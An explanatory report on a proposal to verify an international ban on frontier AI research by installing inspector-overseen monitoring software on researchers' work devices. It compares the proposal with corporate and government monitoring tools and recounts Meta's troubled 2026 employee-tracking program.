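# Monitoring software on AI researchers' work devices, overseen by external inspectors

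## The proposal and the agreement it would serve

Device monitoring overseen by inspectors is a proposed way to check whether AI researchers comply with an international ban on some kinds of AI research. Organizations able to break the ban would install a monitoring client, which records activity, on their staff's work computers. Outside inspectors would oversee the monitoring and have enough access to judge whether the staff were complying. To protect privacy, automated tools could analyze the records so that inspectors would not have to read them all.

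The fullest published statement of the idea is a four-sentence paragraph in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. He points out that companies and government offices with classified material already run similar software. His examples are data loss prevention, which detects or blocks sensitive data leaving an organization; endpoint detection and response, which records activity on a device to catch attacks; and logs of what users do in particular applications. He regards the outside inspector as the new part. He leaves open which data the monitoring software would collect and how anyone would analyze them.

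### Why restrict research as well as chips

Scher builds on a draft treaty that he wrote with three colleagues at MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would hold off artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers could build it safely, which might take decades. Scher and his colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. Nautilus reported in late 2026 that both governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation (*There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*).

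Much of the draft concerns chips. It sets limits on training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps in the computation that trains a model. Governments would forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Further training of existing models could not exceed 10²³ FLOP. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility open to inspection. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest allowed outside such a facility, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

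These limits work only while the amount of computation remains a fair guide to what a model can do, and better algorithms weaken that link. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 100, the gap between the ban and the monitoring threshold, in about 4.2 years. A model at the edge of the ban today would then need only a run too small for anyone to check.

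The treaty's technical body could lower the thresholds in response, but each cut would bring smaller machines under control, and eventually consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it morally undesirable to try. They propose restricting research instead, which would shift surveillance from computer owners in general to a much smaller group of specialists. That surveillance could take the form of software on the specialists' work devices.

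Progress also comes in sudden jumps that the average rate doesn't show. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equivalent to around two years of ordinary progress. Another discovery of that size, or a different approach to AI that needs far less computation than today's, could undermine the chip limits with little warning.

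One fair objection to device monitoring is that chip controls already restrain research, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Scher responds with a 2025 study by his colleague Peter Barnett, which found that developers had produced around half of the algorithmic innovations it examined in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s is half the size of the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. He also notes that many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a researcher who wants to push the frontier must eventually use more chips and becomes easier to detect. Nobody has publicly established how tightly computing power limits frontier research. The more chips the research requires, the less monitoring researchers'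 laptops adds to monitoring data centers.

### The research categories and the parties

The 2025 draft calls research "restricted" if it would materially advance progress toward superintelligence or undermine verification. This includes better training methods for general-purpose systems, methods for training across scattered sites outside monitored facilities, and advances in the design and fabrication of AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, is not restricted. A Research Controls division would divide restricted research into prohibited and controlled categories.

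Scher's later paper uses the words more narrowly and more clearly. Restricted research is prohibited by an agreement, while controlled research is permitted but monitored. He leaves open where the boundary between them should lie. That is reasonable in a survey of verification methods, but anyone building the software would need to know the boundary, because automated analysis needs a rule to apply.

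High-risk organizations and researchers are those relatively likely to carry out impactful restricted research, either because they have the expertise and resources to do it or because their legitimate work resembles it. OpenAI and Anthropic would both qualify. The treaty would require them to stop frontier capabilities research but would let them keep serving existing models to customers. The host organization is the employer whose staff and devices are monitored. The verification authority checks compliance and employs the inspectors, who are never employees of the host.

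Scher treats the makeup of the verification authority as a political question. In the draft treaty, the authority is a Coalition Technical Body, which answers to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Arms control offers some evidence on whether a standing body suits this work. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examines 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. Under bilateral treaties, states inspected each other 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties relied on institutional inspectors 47% of the time, and these inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that transmit data continuously, at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. Monitoring software is more like those cameras than like a visiting team, so the pattern favors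 an institution, to the extent that a correlation among weapons treaties applies to office computers.

The draft agreement requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, without filtering it. If device monitoring went ahead, each government would therefore receive records from researchers' devices in the other country, unless the system kept raw records from the technical body. In the same draft, Scher and colleagues want reports on research verification to keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible, but they do not explain how to reconcile this with the sharing requirement.

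### Device monitoring among the proposed checks

Scher catalogs 28 mechanisms. Eight would help find or deter covert projects, twelve would apply to organizations that have declared themselves to the authorities, five would verify what declared chips are doing, and three are meant to stop dangerous AI systems and know-how from spreading. Within each group he sorts by priority, weighing effectiveness against drawbacks such as development effort and lost privacy. Employee-monitoring software ranks third among the twelve for declared organizations. It comes after AI-assisted code review and full-time auditors resident in the organization, and before measures such as advance registration of research plans, review before publication and signed statements of compliance from employees.

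Scher ranks device software third of twelve methods, but he calls the ranking informal and gives no scores. His conclusion does not mention the software, and instead names automated code review and the monitoring of AI models' inputs and outputs as examples of the best methods for declared organizations. At the bottom of the same group he places a companion measure, controlled work environments, for states that fear monitoring alone would not be enough. Researchers would work in secured rooms without personal devices, and checks would also cover network activity and badge records, similar to the checks some employers use to find staff who secretly hold a second job.

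The draft treaty does not mention device software. Article IX, on verifying the research restrictions, suggests interviews with researchers, tracking of their employment status, and embedded auditors in selected high-risk organizations. The version of *Article IX* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, extends the tracking to researchers' whereabouts. Both lists are open-ended, so the verification authority could add software without a treaty amendment. Article VIII gives further grounds for using software, since it obliges each government to monitor controlled research and make it available for review. However, Scher and colleagues write that verification should rely on non-invasive measures, and continuous recording of someone's work is hard to describe as non-invasive. The 2026 proposal would monitor researchers' working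 day more closely than the treaty's interviews and employment checks would.

How much the software could achieve depends on who is breaking the rules. Scher has three kinds of violator in mind:

- covert state projects, with excellent security and perhaps secret data centers, whose existence the authorities may not even suspect;
- established companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, which the authorities know about and which generally obey the law;
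- academics and other researchers with few resources, who may act from ideology and would progress slowly unless they found a new paradigm.

Device monitoring suits established companies, because it requires a known organization, an inventory of its devices and an employer that can make staff run the client. It can cover independent researchers only if they declare themselves or the authorities identify them, and then only on the machines that run the client. A covert state project would not install it. At most, the client might catch an employee of a declared company helping such a project from a work computer. For covert projects, Scher relies on whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, and he considers secret data centers the hardest problem.

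He also expects a criminal ban by itself to prevent much of the research. He informally guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative and sensitive to whether people believe the ban will be enforced. If he is roughly right, most people under monitoring would be complying, and the violations the software is meant to detect would be rare.

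### How many people it might cover

The estimates start from a count in the 2025 draft, which varies enormously with the definition of a relevant person.

| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Common belief in the field; the head of one Amazon lab put the number he would trust with a very large computing budget below 150 |
| Technical staff of top AI companies | About 5,000 | 2,708 contributors listed for six models, with an allowance for companies that publish too little detail |
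| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Estimated attendance |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Company headcounts that add up to 896,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | 8 million users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, among other figures |

From this, Scher derives a range of thousands to tens of millions and settles on tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure. That is a plausible order of magnitude for the number of people who could contribute to frontier research. The number of devices could be higher, because many researchers use more than one computer and a host organization might have to cover engineers and managers who never appear on a list of contributors. If the agreement also restricted chip research, the hardware workforce would become a candidate for monitoring too, although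 Scher and colleagues think it would be cheaper to monitor semiconductor companies than their individual employees.

These figures include only humans, but Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. He notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring of people, but that AI systems are trivial to copy and much harder to detect. A regime designed around a few tens of thousands of employees would then cover a shrinking share of the research it was meant to check.

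### The state of the literature

Very little has been written about this mechanism beyond the paragraph itself. Scher presented the paper at a 2026 workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference, and the announcement describes it as early work. Most earlier writing on verification concentrates on hardware and models. A 2024 report by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, condensed in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), covers locating chips, checking that they are not running large-scale training, and certifying evaluations of models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) covers rules on large-scale development and deployment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues include "voluntary telemetry" in the monitoring network they sketch for an AI treaty, alongside data on power grids and chip exports, but they do not develop the idea.

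No public specification, pilot or dedicated critique of inspector-overseen device monitoring seems to have followed. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) makes the closest later proposal, "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would read the output of monitoring systems that AI companies already operate. The closest thing to a trial is a set of voluntary agreements from November 2026, described in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, that admit four outside assessors to OpenAI. They will study models and safeguards rather than employees' computers.

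## How existing workplace monitoring tools work, and what inspectors would need that they lack

Scher names data loss prevention (DLP) and endpoint detection and response (EDR) as models for the software. Another kind of tool, user activity monitoring (UAM), records what an identified person types, views and opens, and the US government requires it on its classified systems. Scher also names logging within particular applications, which is similar to UAM but narrower.

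To see how the families differ, suppose a researcher at a declared AI company copies a training script (the program that sets up and runs a model's training) into a new repository, which stores code and its history of changes. She may be tidying up an approved project or starting one that the agreement prohibits.

### Data loss prevention

Data loss prevention (DLP) software examines files, messages and copied text when a user tries to move them. It records or blocks the action if the content counts as sensitive and the destination is prohibited. The employer decides what counts as sensitive. Microsoft's *Discover and define sensitive information types* covers four ways to define sensitive content in Purview, the company's data-protection suite: patterns, exact data matching, document fingerprints and trained classifiers.

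A pattern describes the shape of a piece of text. Credit card numbers, for example, have a known length and a last digit that can be calculated from the others, and a nearby word such as "expires" makes a match more convincing. By March 2026 Microsoft 365 had more than 300 ready-made definitions, from passport numbers to bank account numbers, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Test a File Against DLP Sensitive Information Types* (2026). Customers can add their own, so an AI company could write one for the code name of a secret project. A new training method has no fixed spelling or format, so a pattern would recognize it only if the researchers used a telltale name.

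Exact data matching compares text with a list of real values, such as the account numbers of a company's customers. It raises fewer false alarms than pattern matching, because a random string of digits will rarely appear on the list, but it can only recognize values that are already listed.

Document fingerprinting extends the idea from single values to whole texts. The administrator uploads a standard form, such as a blank patent application, and the software converts its text into a short code called a hash. It can then recognize completed copies of the form. According to Microsoft's *Document fingerprinting*, Purview stores only the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the original from it. The administrator can require an exact match or set a minimum share of the form's text, between 30% and 90%, that a file must contain. A lower threshold misses fewer copies but raises more false alarms.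 The feature doesn't work on password-protected files, image-only files or files larger than 4 MB, and an organization can create only about 100 fingerprints.

A verification authority might use fingerprints to look for known prohibited code, although nobody seems to have proposed this. Fingerprints would find copies and lightly edited versions, but they would often miss an algorithm that a researcher had rewritten from scratch, since the two versions might share little text. Lowering the threshold for a match would not help much, because it would also flag ordinary training scripts, which share long stretches of routine code for loading data and saving results.

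Trained classifiers learn a category from examples. Microsoft said in an earlier announcement that it offered more than 70 ready-made ones, for categories including legal agreements, financial documents and intellectual property, and customers can train their own. This is the only one of the four methods that could plausibly recognize restricted research described in unfamiliar words. It is unclear whether it could do so accurately enough, since recognizing restricted research is far harder than recognizing a contract.

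The software applies these tests when a user does something that could leak data. Microsoft's *Learn about Endpoint data loss prevention* explains that, on Windows and Mac computers, the software can detect an upload to a restricted cloud service or the opening of a protected file in an unapproved browser. Packt's *Configuring Endpoint DLP settings* also lists copying from a protected file into another application and copying to a USB drive. Administrators choose how strict the software is. The training scenarios in Microsoft's *Explore Endpoint data loss prevention* range from silent recording, through alerts and blocks that the user can override, to restrictions on pasting sensitive text into a browser. Administrators can also exempt whole departments, as in Microsoft's example of a legal department that needs to send patent documents to other organizations.

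A typical data loss prevention (DLP) policy would let the researcher copy the script to a new repository on the company's own code server, because nothing has left the company. It might block the upload if the repository belonged to her personal account on an outside site. Both results are correct for a tool that protects company secrets, because they depend on where the script is going and how confidential it is. The same policy would allow a prohibited experiment on the company server and could block the upload of a harmless teaching example that contained a few proprietary lines.

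### Endpoint detection and response

EDR gets its information from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs must go through to start other programs, open files or use the network. An EDR client registers with the kernel to be notified of these events. On Windows it usually does so through a driver, on a Mac through Apple's Endpoint Security framework, and on Linux often through eBPF, a facility for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel.

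When a program starts, the client typically records the program's file, the command that launched it, the user's account and the program that started it. It also records which files the program creates, changes or deletes, and which addresses it contacts. The client sends these records to a central server, where security staff can search the history of many machines at once.

Much of the value comes from linking the records. A Word document that starts a command shell is slightly odd. If the shell then downloads an unknown program and sets it to start at every login, the sequence resembles a known kind of attack, and a rule can describe it. Other rules match files and network addresses that security companies have already tied to attackers. Behavioral models score how far a sequence of events departs from what is normal for that machine, or how closely it resembles past attacks. A match or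 a high score raises an alert, and the system may also stop the program or disconnect the computer from the network.

Behavior has limits as evidence. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Jeremy Canale and Fabien Soulis (2026) tested those limits on the related problem of finding AI agents that employees run on Windows computers without permission. Such an agent stays connected to a remote language model and runs commands. Ordinary software installers, code editors with a built-in terminal and administrators' scripts also connect to remote services and run commands. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioral twin", the same program connected to a service unrelated to AI. In their trial of 12 synthetic agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless workloads, run five times on one workstation, two simple behavioral rules wrongly flagged every twin.

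Canale and Soulis's own detector did better because it also checked the remote service's identity against a catalog of 39 tools and 184 entries for language-model services. It flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of the runs. Canale and Soulis regard the trial as too small to rank detectors, which is fair for a test on a single machine. Their detector scans once an hour, and only about one scan in three detected an agent that worked on and off. EDR avoids this gap because it records continuously.

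This problem would be worse for restricted research. A permitted training run and a prohibited one might use the same programming language, software libraries and company server. Monitoring software could not tell them apart by identifying the remote service, because the difference lies in the code or in what the researcher is trying to learn from it.

In the example, an EDR client would record that the researcher opened a command window, started a version-control program and connected to the code server. Engineers do this many times a day, so it would not trigger an alert. An alert would be more likely if an unknown program had used her account to send the script to an unfamiliar address. The records would probably include the script's file name and might include its hash, but EDR does not usually keep the full text of every file. An inspector with only these records would know that she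 had copied a file whose name suggested a training script, but would have little basis for judging the research.

### User activity monitoring

User activity monitoring (UAM) collects far more, and the US government has published much of what it requires. Executive Order 13587, which President Obama signed in October 2011, told every agency that operates or uses classified computer networks to set up a program against insider threats, meaning people who use their authorized access to harm national security. Minimum standards issued in November 2012 required agencies to monitor user activity on all classified networks. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) reproduces both texts. The task force, which the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence co-chair, writes the standards and assesses agencies against them.

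Neither text says exactly which data the software must be able to capture. Directive 504 of the Committee on National Security Systems, issued in February 2014, does. It defines UAM as the ability to record an individual's actions "at any time, on any device accessing U.S. Government information". The National Insider Threat Task Force's *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM* (2017) gives its five minimum capabilities:

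- recording keystrokes;
- capturing the full content of applications, including email, chat, and data that the user imports or exports;
- capturing images of the screen;
- "file shadowing", or tracking documents even after their names and locations change;
- tying all of these data to a specific user.

The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) keeps the first four and lists the ability to set triggers as the fifth. A trigger is a set of logical conditions that produces an alert when incoming data meet them. The public record may not show the whole requirement, because the Task Force lists a later version of the directive, from September 2016, among documents not available for public release. That version adds controls on users with special system privileges.

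The guide distinguishes UAM from ordinary audit logs, which record events such as logins, file copies, uploads and printing. Good analysis of these logs can reproduce much of UAM, but they usually lack keystrokes, screen images and file contents. An agency can buy one product that does everything or combine several, including DLP software and tools that collect logs from across a network, so the three families overlap in practice. Some agencies can watch a user's screen in near real time.

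Analysts compare each alert with records from elsewhere in the agency, which may include security files, foreign travel, performance reviews and disciplinary history. Someone who suddenly opens hundreds of unfamiliar files might be stealing them or might have just changed jobs, and a personnel record can show which. If the records don't support an innocent explanation, the program opens an inquiry or refers the case to investigators.

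Under the standards, only insider-threat staff who need the records for their duties should have access to them, and cleared officials chosen by the agency head review whether the program respects the law and people's privacy. The guide recommends further precautions. Some agencies store the data on a separate network, and several have supervisors, colleagues or third-party staff check the analysts' own activity. Employees must sign an agreement acknowledging the monitoring.

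The guide also tells programs to keep the details of their triggers from the agency's computer staff, who install the monitoring software. Many of them have wide access to other systems, so a disloyal one could do great damage. This advice is relevant to inspectors because it treats the people who run the technology as possible offenders. It does not treat the agency's leaders the same way. The official in charge of the program reports to the head of the agency, who appoints that official and chooses the reviewers.

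If the AI company ran UAM to this standard, the software could capture the researcher's commands, the text of the script, the name of the repository and any chat in which she explained the script's purpose. A trigger might alert an analyst if she copied an unusual number of files or opened a project she did not belong to. The analyst would check her assignment, find that she had permission to use the script and close the case. That would be proper, because the analyst's job is to decide whether she has betrayed her employer. Judging the research is not part of that job, even though the record might contain all the evidence needed to do it.

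Tying data to a person is less informative when AI agents do some of the work. The guide defines a user as either an individual or a process acting on that individual's behalf. Canale and Soulis point out that agents on a workstation run with their user's privileges. If the researcher's coding agent had copied the script, the records might show that she did. Official guidance on insider threats is still adjusting. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) updated its own guide in September 2026, for the first time since 2020, as organizations were dealing with a fast-growing number of agents, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026).

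### Behavior analytics and application logs

Employers often add user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA), which looks for unusual behavior across the records that other tools produce. A UEBA system typically learns what is normal for a person from her own and her colleagues' past behavior, then scores departures from it. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 sources on workplace surveillance and describes organizations using UEBA with detailed log analysis to build a fuller picture of insider attacks. It also warns that excessive alerts can hide the ones that matter.

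This approach is especially weak when the employer organizes the violation. If a company assigned twenty people to a prohibited project, copying training scripts into that project's repositories would be normal for the group. A colleague who left the project for permitted work might look more unusual than the people who stayed. Comparing each company's staff with staff at other companies might help, but the verification authority would have to pool records from rivals.

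Logs from individual applications are narrower and often more dependable. A code-hosting service can record who created a repository, when, and which account added files to it. The service keeps this record on its server, so it exists even if the monitoring client on the researcher's laptop has failed. Inspectors could use these logs to check the client's records. However, the employer or its supplier would still hold the logs, and the entry for a new repository would not show what the repository was for.

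### Monitoring when the employer may be the violator

Existing tools collect much of what an inspector might want to see. Their gaps come mostly from being designed to protect the organization that installs them. The table compares these tools with the proposal. In the last column, the inspectors' role and the automated filtering come from Scher, and the rest is inferred from the agreement's purpose.

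| | DLP | EDR | UAM on US classified systems | Inspector-overseen monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | The employer, often starting from the vendor's templates | The vendor and the employer's security team | The agency, within national standards | The verification authority, applying the agreement |
| Who reads the output | The employer's security or compliance staff | The employer's security team or a firm it hires | The agency's authorized insider-threat staff | Inspectors, possibly after automated filtering |
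| Whom it guards against | Careless or dishonest staff | Attackers, including those using stolen accounts | Staff who misuse their access | Researchers and the employer itself |
| What it looks for | Sensitive content on its way out | Behavior typical of an attack | Signs of espionage, leaks or other misuse | Restricted research |
| What silence proves | No recognized sensitive content passed a monitored exit | Nothing matched a rule or looked unusual enough | No trigger fired on a monitored system | Very little, unless inspectors know that the monitoring was complete and honest |

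The last row matters most. A company that buys DLP software wants it to work, so it has good reason to install the client on every laptop, keep the rules up to date and investigate alerts. A month without serious alerts is therefore mildly reassuring. A company hiding a prohibited project would want the software to miss that project, and it would control the administrator accounts, the list of devices and the server that receives the records. Without hacking anything, it could exempt the project's team from the rules, as an ordinary DLP customer exempts its lawyers. It could also leave a dozen laptops off the inventory or mark real alerts as false alarms. The inspectors would then see no more signs of a problem than they would at an honest company.

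Existing tools come much closer to what inspectors need when the employer is honest and one researcher breaks the rules. The company would want to catch that person, if only to avoid punishment. The verification authority could supply a rule describing restricted research, and the company's security staff could run it alongside their existing rules. Good rules would still be hard to write, but nobody would have to redesign the software to work under a hostile employer. This may be the most realistic early use of such monitoring, although it would miss the violations that other governments would fear most.

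To guard against a dishonest employer, inspectors would first need to control the monitoring rules. The verification authority would have to write the rules and approve any exemptions, because an exemption that hides a trade secret could also hide a prohibited experiment. This would cause friction, since companies have legitimate reasons to exclude some work, such as confidential advice from their lawyers, and someone outside the company would have to judge those requests.

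Inspectors would also need monitoring results, including alerts about research and records of breaks in the monitoring, to reach them without passing through a system the employer can edit. A government list of events that classified systems should log, reproduced by the National Insider Threat Task Force, includes disabling the audit mechanism and changing the logging policy. An employer's security team treats such an event as a possible sign of a disloyal employee, but an inspector would have to consider whether the employer had instructed the security team to do it.

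A monitoring client can only report on a computer where it is installed, so the verification authority would need its own list of relevant people and machines, perhaps built from payroll, equipment purchases and records of which devices connect to the company's network. It would also need to confirm that each client's software was unaltered, which is a separate technical problem.

Finally, inspectors would need context for the activity that gets flagged. Insider-threat analysts work for the same organization as the people they monitor, so they can look up a person's job, manager and travel. An outside inspector who received a flag about the researcher's script would not know which project she belonged to or what the company had approved. The company could explain, but it might be the one breaking the rules. The inspector would therefore need project records, and ideally a way to check them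 against evidence the company had not prepared for the inspection.

### How new is outside oversight?

Scher is right that the outside inspector is new if the arrangement is taken as a whole, but most of its parts have closer precedents than the corporate security software he compares it to.

Some US agencies already monitor another agency's staff. When an agency uses a classified network that another agency runs, the agency running it must provide the user activity monitoring (UAM). A written agreement sets out what the provider will collect and how it will report suspicious behavior, and some providers also give the user's agency direct access to the results. As in the proposal, one body employs the user and another runs the monitoring software. But the results go back to the user's agency, which is the party the system protects.

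Outsiders also inspect the monitoring programs. Executive Order 13587 provides for independent assessments by the National Insider Threat Task Force, whose guide draws on assessments of more than 97 departments and agencies. Under the order, the task force must consult the head of another agency before examining that agency's systems. Assessors can still find a weak program this way, but the advance notice would give a determined violator time to prepare.

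Private companies that handle classified material have a similar arrangement. They must run insider-threat programs that monitor their own staff, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) assesses whether they comply, as its *Industrial Security Letter 2026-01* (2026) restates. Each company must appoint one of its own employees, a US citizen with a security clearance, to manage the program. DCSA judges the program as a whole, while the company's own people look for the threats.

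Financial regulation comes closer to the proposal's purpose, because the firm itself may be the wrongdoer. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to keep their business communications for at least three years and to produce copies promptly when the SEC asks. European Union rules require investment firms to record phone calls and electronic messages related to client orders. In both cases, the firm collects the records that a regulator may later use against it.

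The SEC also partly addresses the problem of missing records by penalizing firms that fail to keep them, without having to show what the records said. In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage business agreed to pay the agency $125 million because employees had discussed business in text messages and WhatsApp chats that the firm had not preserved. A research agreement could similarly treat an unexplained gap in monitoring as a violation in itself. The financial rules are much narrower than Scher's proposal, however. They cover communications about the firm's business, and regulators usually ask for particular records when they have a reason to look.

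Courts sometimes place a monitor inside a company that has broken the law. In 2013 a federal judge found that Apple had conspired to raise the price of e-books and appointed Michael Bromwich, a former Justice Department inspector general, to monitor the company's compliance with competition law. He could interview employees and examine company documents, and Apple fought hard over the extent of those powers. Such monitors work for the court, although the company pays them. They rely mainly on interviews and documents and do not receive a continuous record of what employees do on their computers.

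Under national security agreements, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, can require a company to accept an outside monitor as a condition of approval. Some foreign-owned defense contractors must supervise electronic communications with their parent companies, so that the parent cannot obtain classified information or interfere with classified work. This resembles the proposal because supervising employees' messages is meant partly to restrain the company's owner. However, the supervision covers only communications with the parent, and it protects the secrets of the government that imposes it.

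Scher cites two further precedents, for other mechanisms in his catalog. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and the Chemical Weapons Convention gives international inspectors access to records at the facilities they visit. The parties to that treaty have thus agreed to let foreign officials read domestic companies' files, which describe chemicals and production equipment. None of these precedents gives an international body a continuous record of individual employees' work, and in the AI industry much of the commercial value lies in the ideas that such a record would contain.

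## What the software would record on work devices, and what it would miss

Scher leaves open which data the software would collect. Inspectors would need enough to judge the research, but collecting too much would also give them the company's ideas and details of its employees' private lives. No published proposal ranks the options for this purpose, but existing workplace tools provide a possible order, from those that only list devices to those that record everything a person types and views.

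### From device lists to screen recordings

An inventory is the least intrusive option. The client would report each computer's serial number, user, operating system and installed programs. Inspectors could then check which machines the host organization had enrolled and whether each one still ran the client. They might also notice chip-design software on the laptop of someone who supposedly worked on chatbots. But a list of programs would usually reveal little about a researcher's work, because most people in the field use the same tools, such as PyTorch, a library for building and training neural networks. Canale and Soulis add that an inventory of installed products misses a script of a few dozen lines, because the script has no installer. The privacy risk is small, although the list might reveal personal information, such as the use of a diabetes or dating app.

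Event metadata describes activity but not its content. It records when someone logged in, which programs she started, what she named her files, which servers she contacted and how much data she moved. EDR clients already collect most of this. Inspectors might see a team with no approved training work start connecting to a training cluster every night. They would then have reason to ask why, but could rarely learn the answer from the metadata alone. Over several months, the same records would reveal an employee's working hours, her breaks, and her visits to the websites of a cancer clinic, a labor union or a rival company's recruiters.

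Code changes and experiment submissions are much closer to the research itself, because researchers test most ideas in AI by writing code and running it. A version-control system stores each change with its author, the time and usually a short explanation. When a researcher submits an experiment to a cluster, she specifies the code, data, settings and number of chips. Together, these records could show that someone had replaced a standard training method with a new one and was testing it at increasing scale. They contain little about anyone's private life but much of what a competitor would like to know, and most of it would concern permitted work.

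Code doesn't always show what it is for. The same change to a training script might make a medical model cheaper to train or a general-purpose model more capable. Plans, meeting notes, emails and chat messages often explain which the researcher intended. These records also contain details of colleagues' illnesses, complaints about managers, advice from the company's lawyers, and messages from outsiders who never agreed to the monitoring.

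Transcripts from AI assistants may be even more revealing. A researcher who asks an assistant for help has to describe her goal in plain language, often before she has written any code, and the transcript may also list every command the assistant ran. People also ask the same assistants about symptoms, divorces and disputes with landlords. Scher separately proposes running classifiers over the prompts, outputs and tool use of AI models on monitored chips. This would collect much of the same material from the servers instead of the laptop.

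Keystroke logs and screen images are the most intrusive option. They capture sentences a researcher deletes before sending and files she views on a remote machine without saving them to her laptop. They can also capture passwords, bank balances and the faces of other people on a video call. For code and messages, they mostly duplicate, in messier form, records that servers already hold. They would be most useful for recording activity in programs that keep no logs of their own.

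Code changes and experiment submissions therefore look like the best place to start, since they offer strong evidence about research and intrude only modestly on employees' privacy. Inspectors could ask for documents and transcripts when the purpose of an experiment was unclear. The case for recording every keystroke is much weaker, and the only detailed example from an AI company went badly.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

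In April 2026 Meta began installing recording software on its US employees' computers to collect training data for AI agents that could do office work, not to check compliance. The tool would capture mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in a list of work-related apps and websites, and occasional snapshots of the screen, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data*. According to an internal memo, Meta's models still handled things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts poorly. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the company would use the data only to train models, never to assess employees' performance, and that it had safeguards to protect sensitive content.

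Meta employees were worried about the tool from the start. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes exchanges from their internal discussions. One employee asked whether there was a way to opt out, and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, replied that there wasn't on a company laptop. The tool could record activity in Gmail, so Bosworth suggested that anyone with concerns avoid checking personal email at work. When employees asked what kind of privacy review the project had completed, he answered, "the usual kind?" Meta did not install the tool in Europe, where privacy and labor protections are stronger.

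By late May the program looked broader than Meta had first described. Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta tool to track employee mouse clicks on collision course* reported that it drew data from more than 200 apps and websites. It also captured emails and direct messages that people outside the United States sent to American colleagues. Meta responded that it was interested in how people used their computers, not in what was on their screens. It said it would separate the data from identifying information, which meant it could not look up or delete one person's records. Some employees complained that the tool had used up a month's home internet allowance within days.

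One employee used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to analyze the tool's log files. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta Isn't Scrapping Its Controversial Employee Tracking Programme*, the analysis found records of code changes, websites visited, clipboard activity and when the computer went to sleep or woke up. Jacobs noted in *Meta's AI training effort is capturing employee emails and browsing history* that a Meta spokesperson called such claims "fundamentally inaccurate" but did not address the technical details. The exact scope of the recording remains in dispute.

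In June Meta made concessions, allowing employees to pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and to request exemptions. People who handled sensitive content or feared bandwidth problems at home were among those eligible, according to heise's *After protests*. Meta also said that the tool would summarize activity instead of recording the exact words people typed, and that only a few engineers could access the raw data.

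On June 18 Meta discovered that its employees' data was open to other staff, and its first attempt to fix this failed, Outlook Business reported. The exposure covered 45,000 database tables, according to an internal security notice cited in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. The tables included full AI prompts, transcriptions, private conversations and performance data. One employee said that personal tax and medical records were also exposed (Quartz, 2026). Meta rated the incident 2 on a scale from 0, the most severe, to 5.

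Bosworth had earlier promised that the data would be "tightly controlled", according to Landymore's *Meta’s Program That Spies on Every Employee’s Computer Just Blew Up*. Meta paused the program on June 22 (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*). The company said it had no sign that employees had improperly accessed the data. A source told Reuters that collection had not yet stopped for every user at that point, Quartz reported. By mid-September the program was still suspended but not canceled, and Meta planned to make participation optional if it resumed (Business Standard, 2026, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*).

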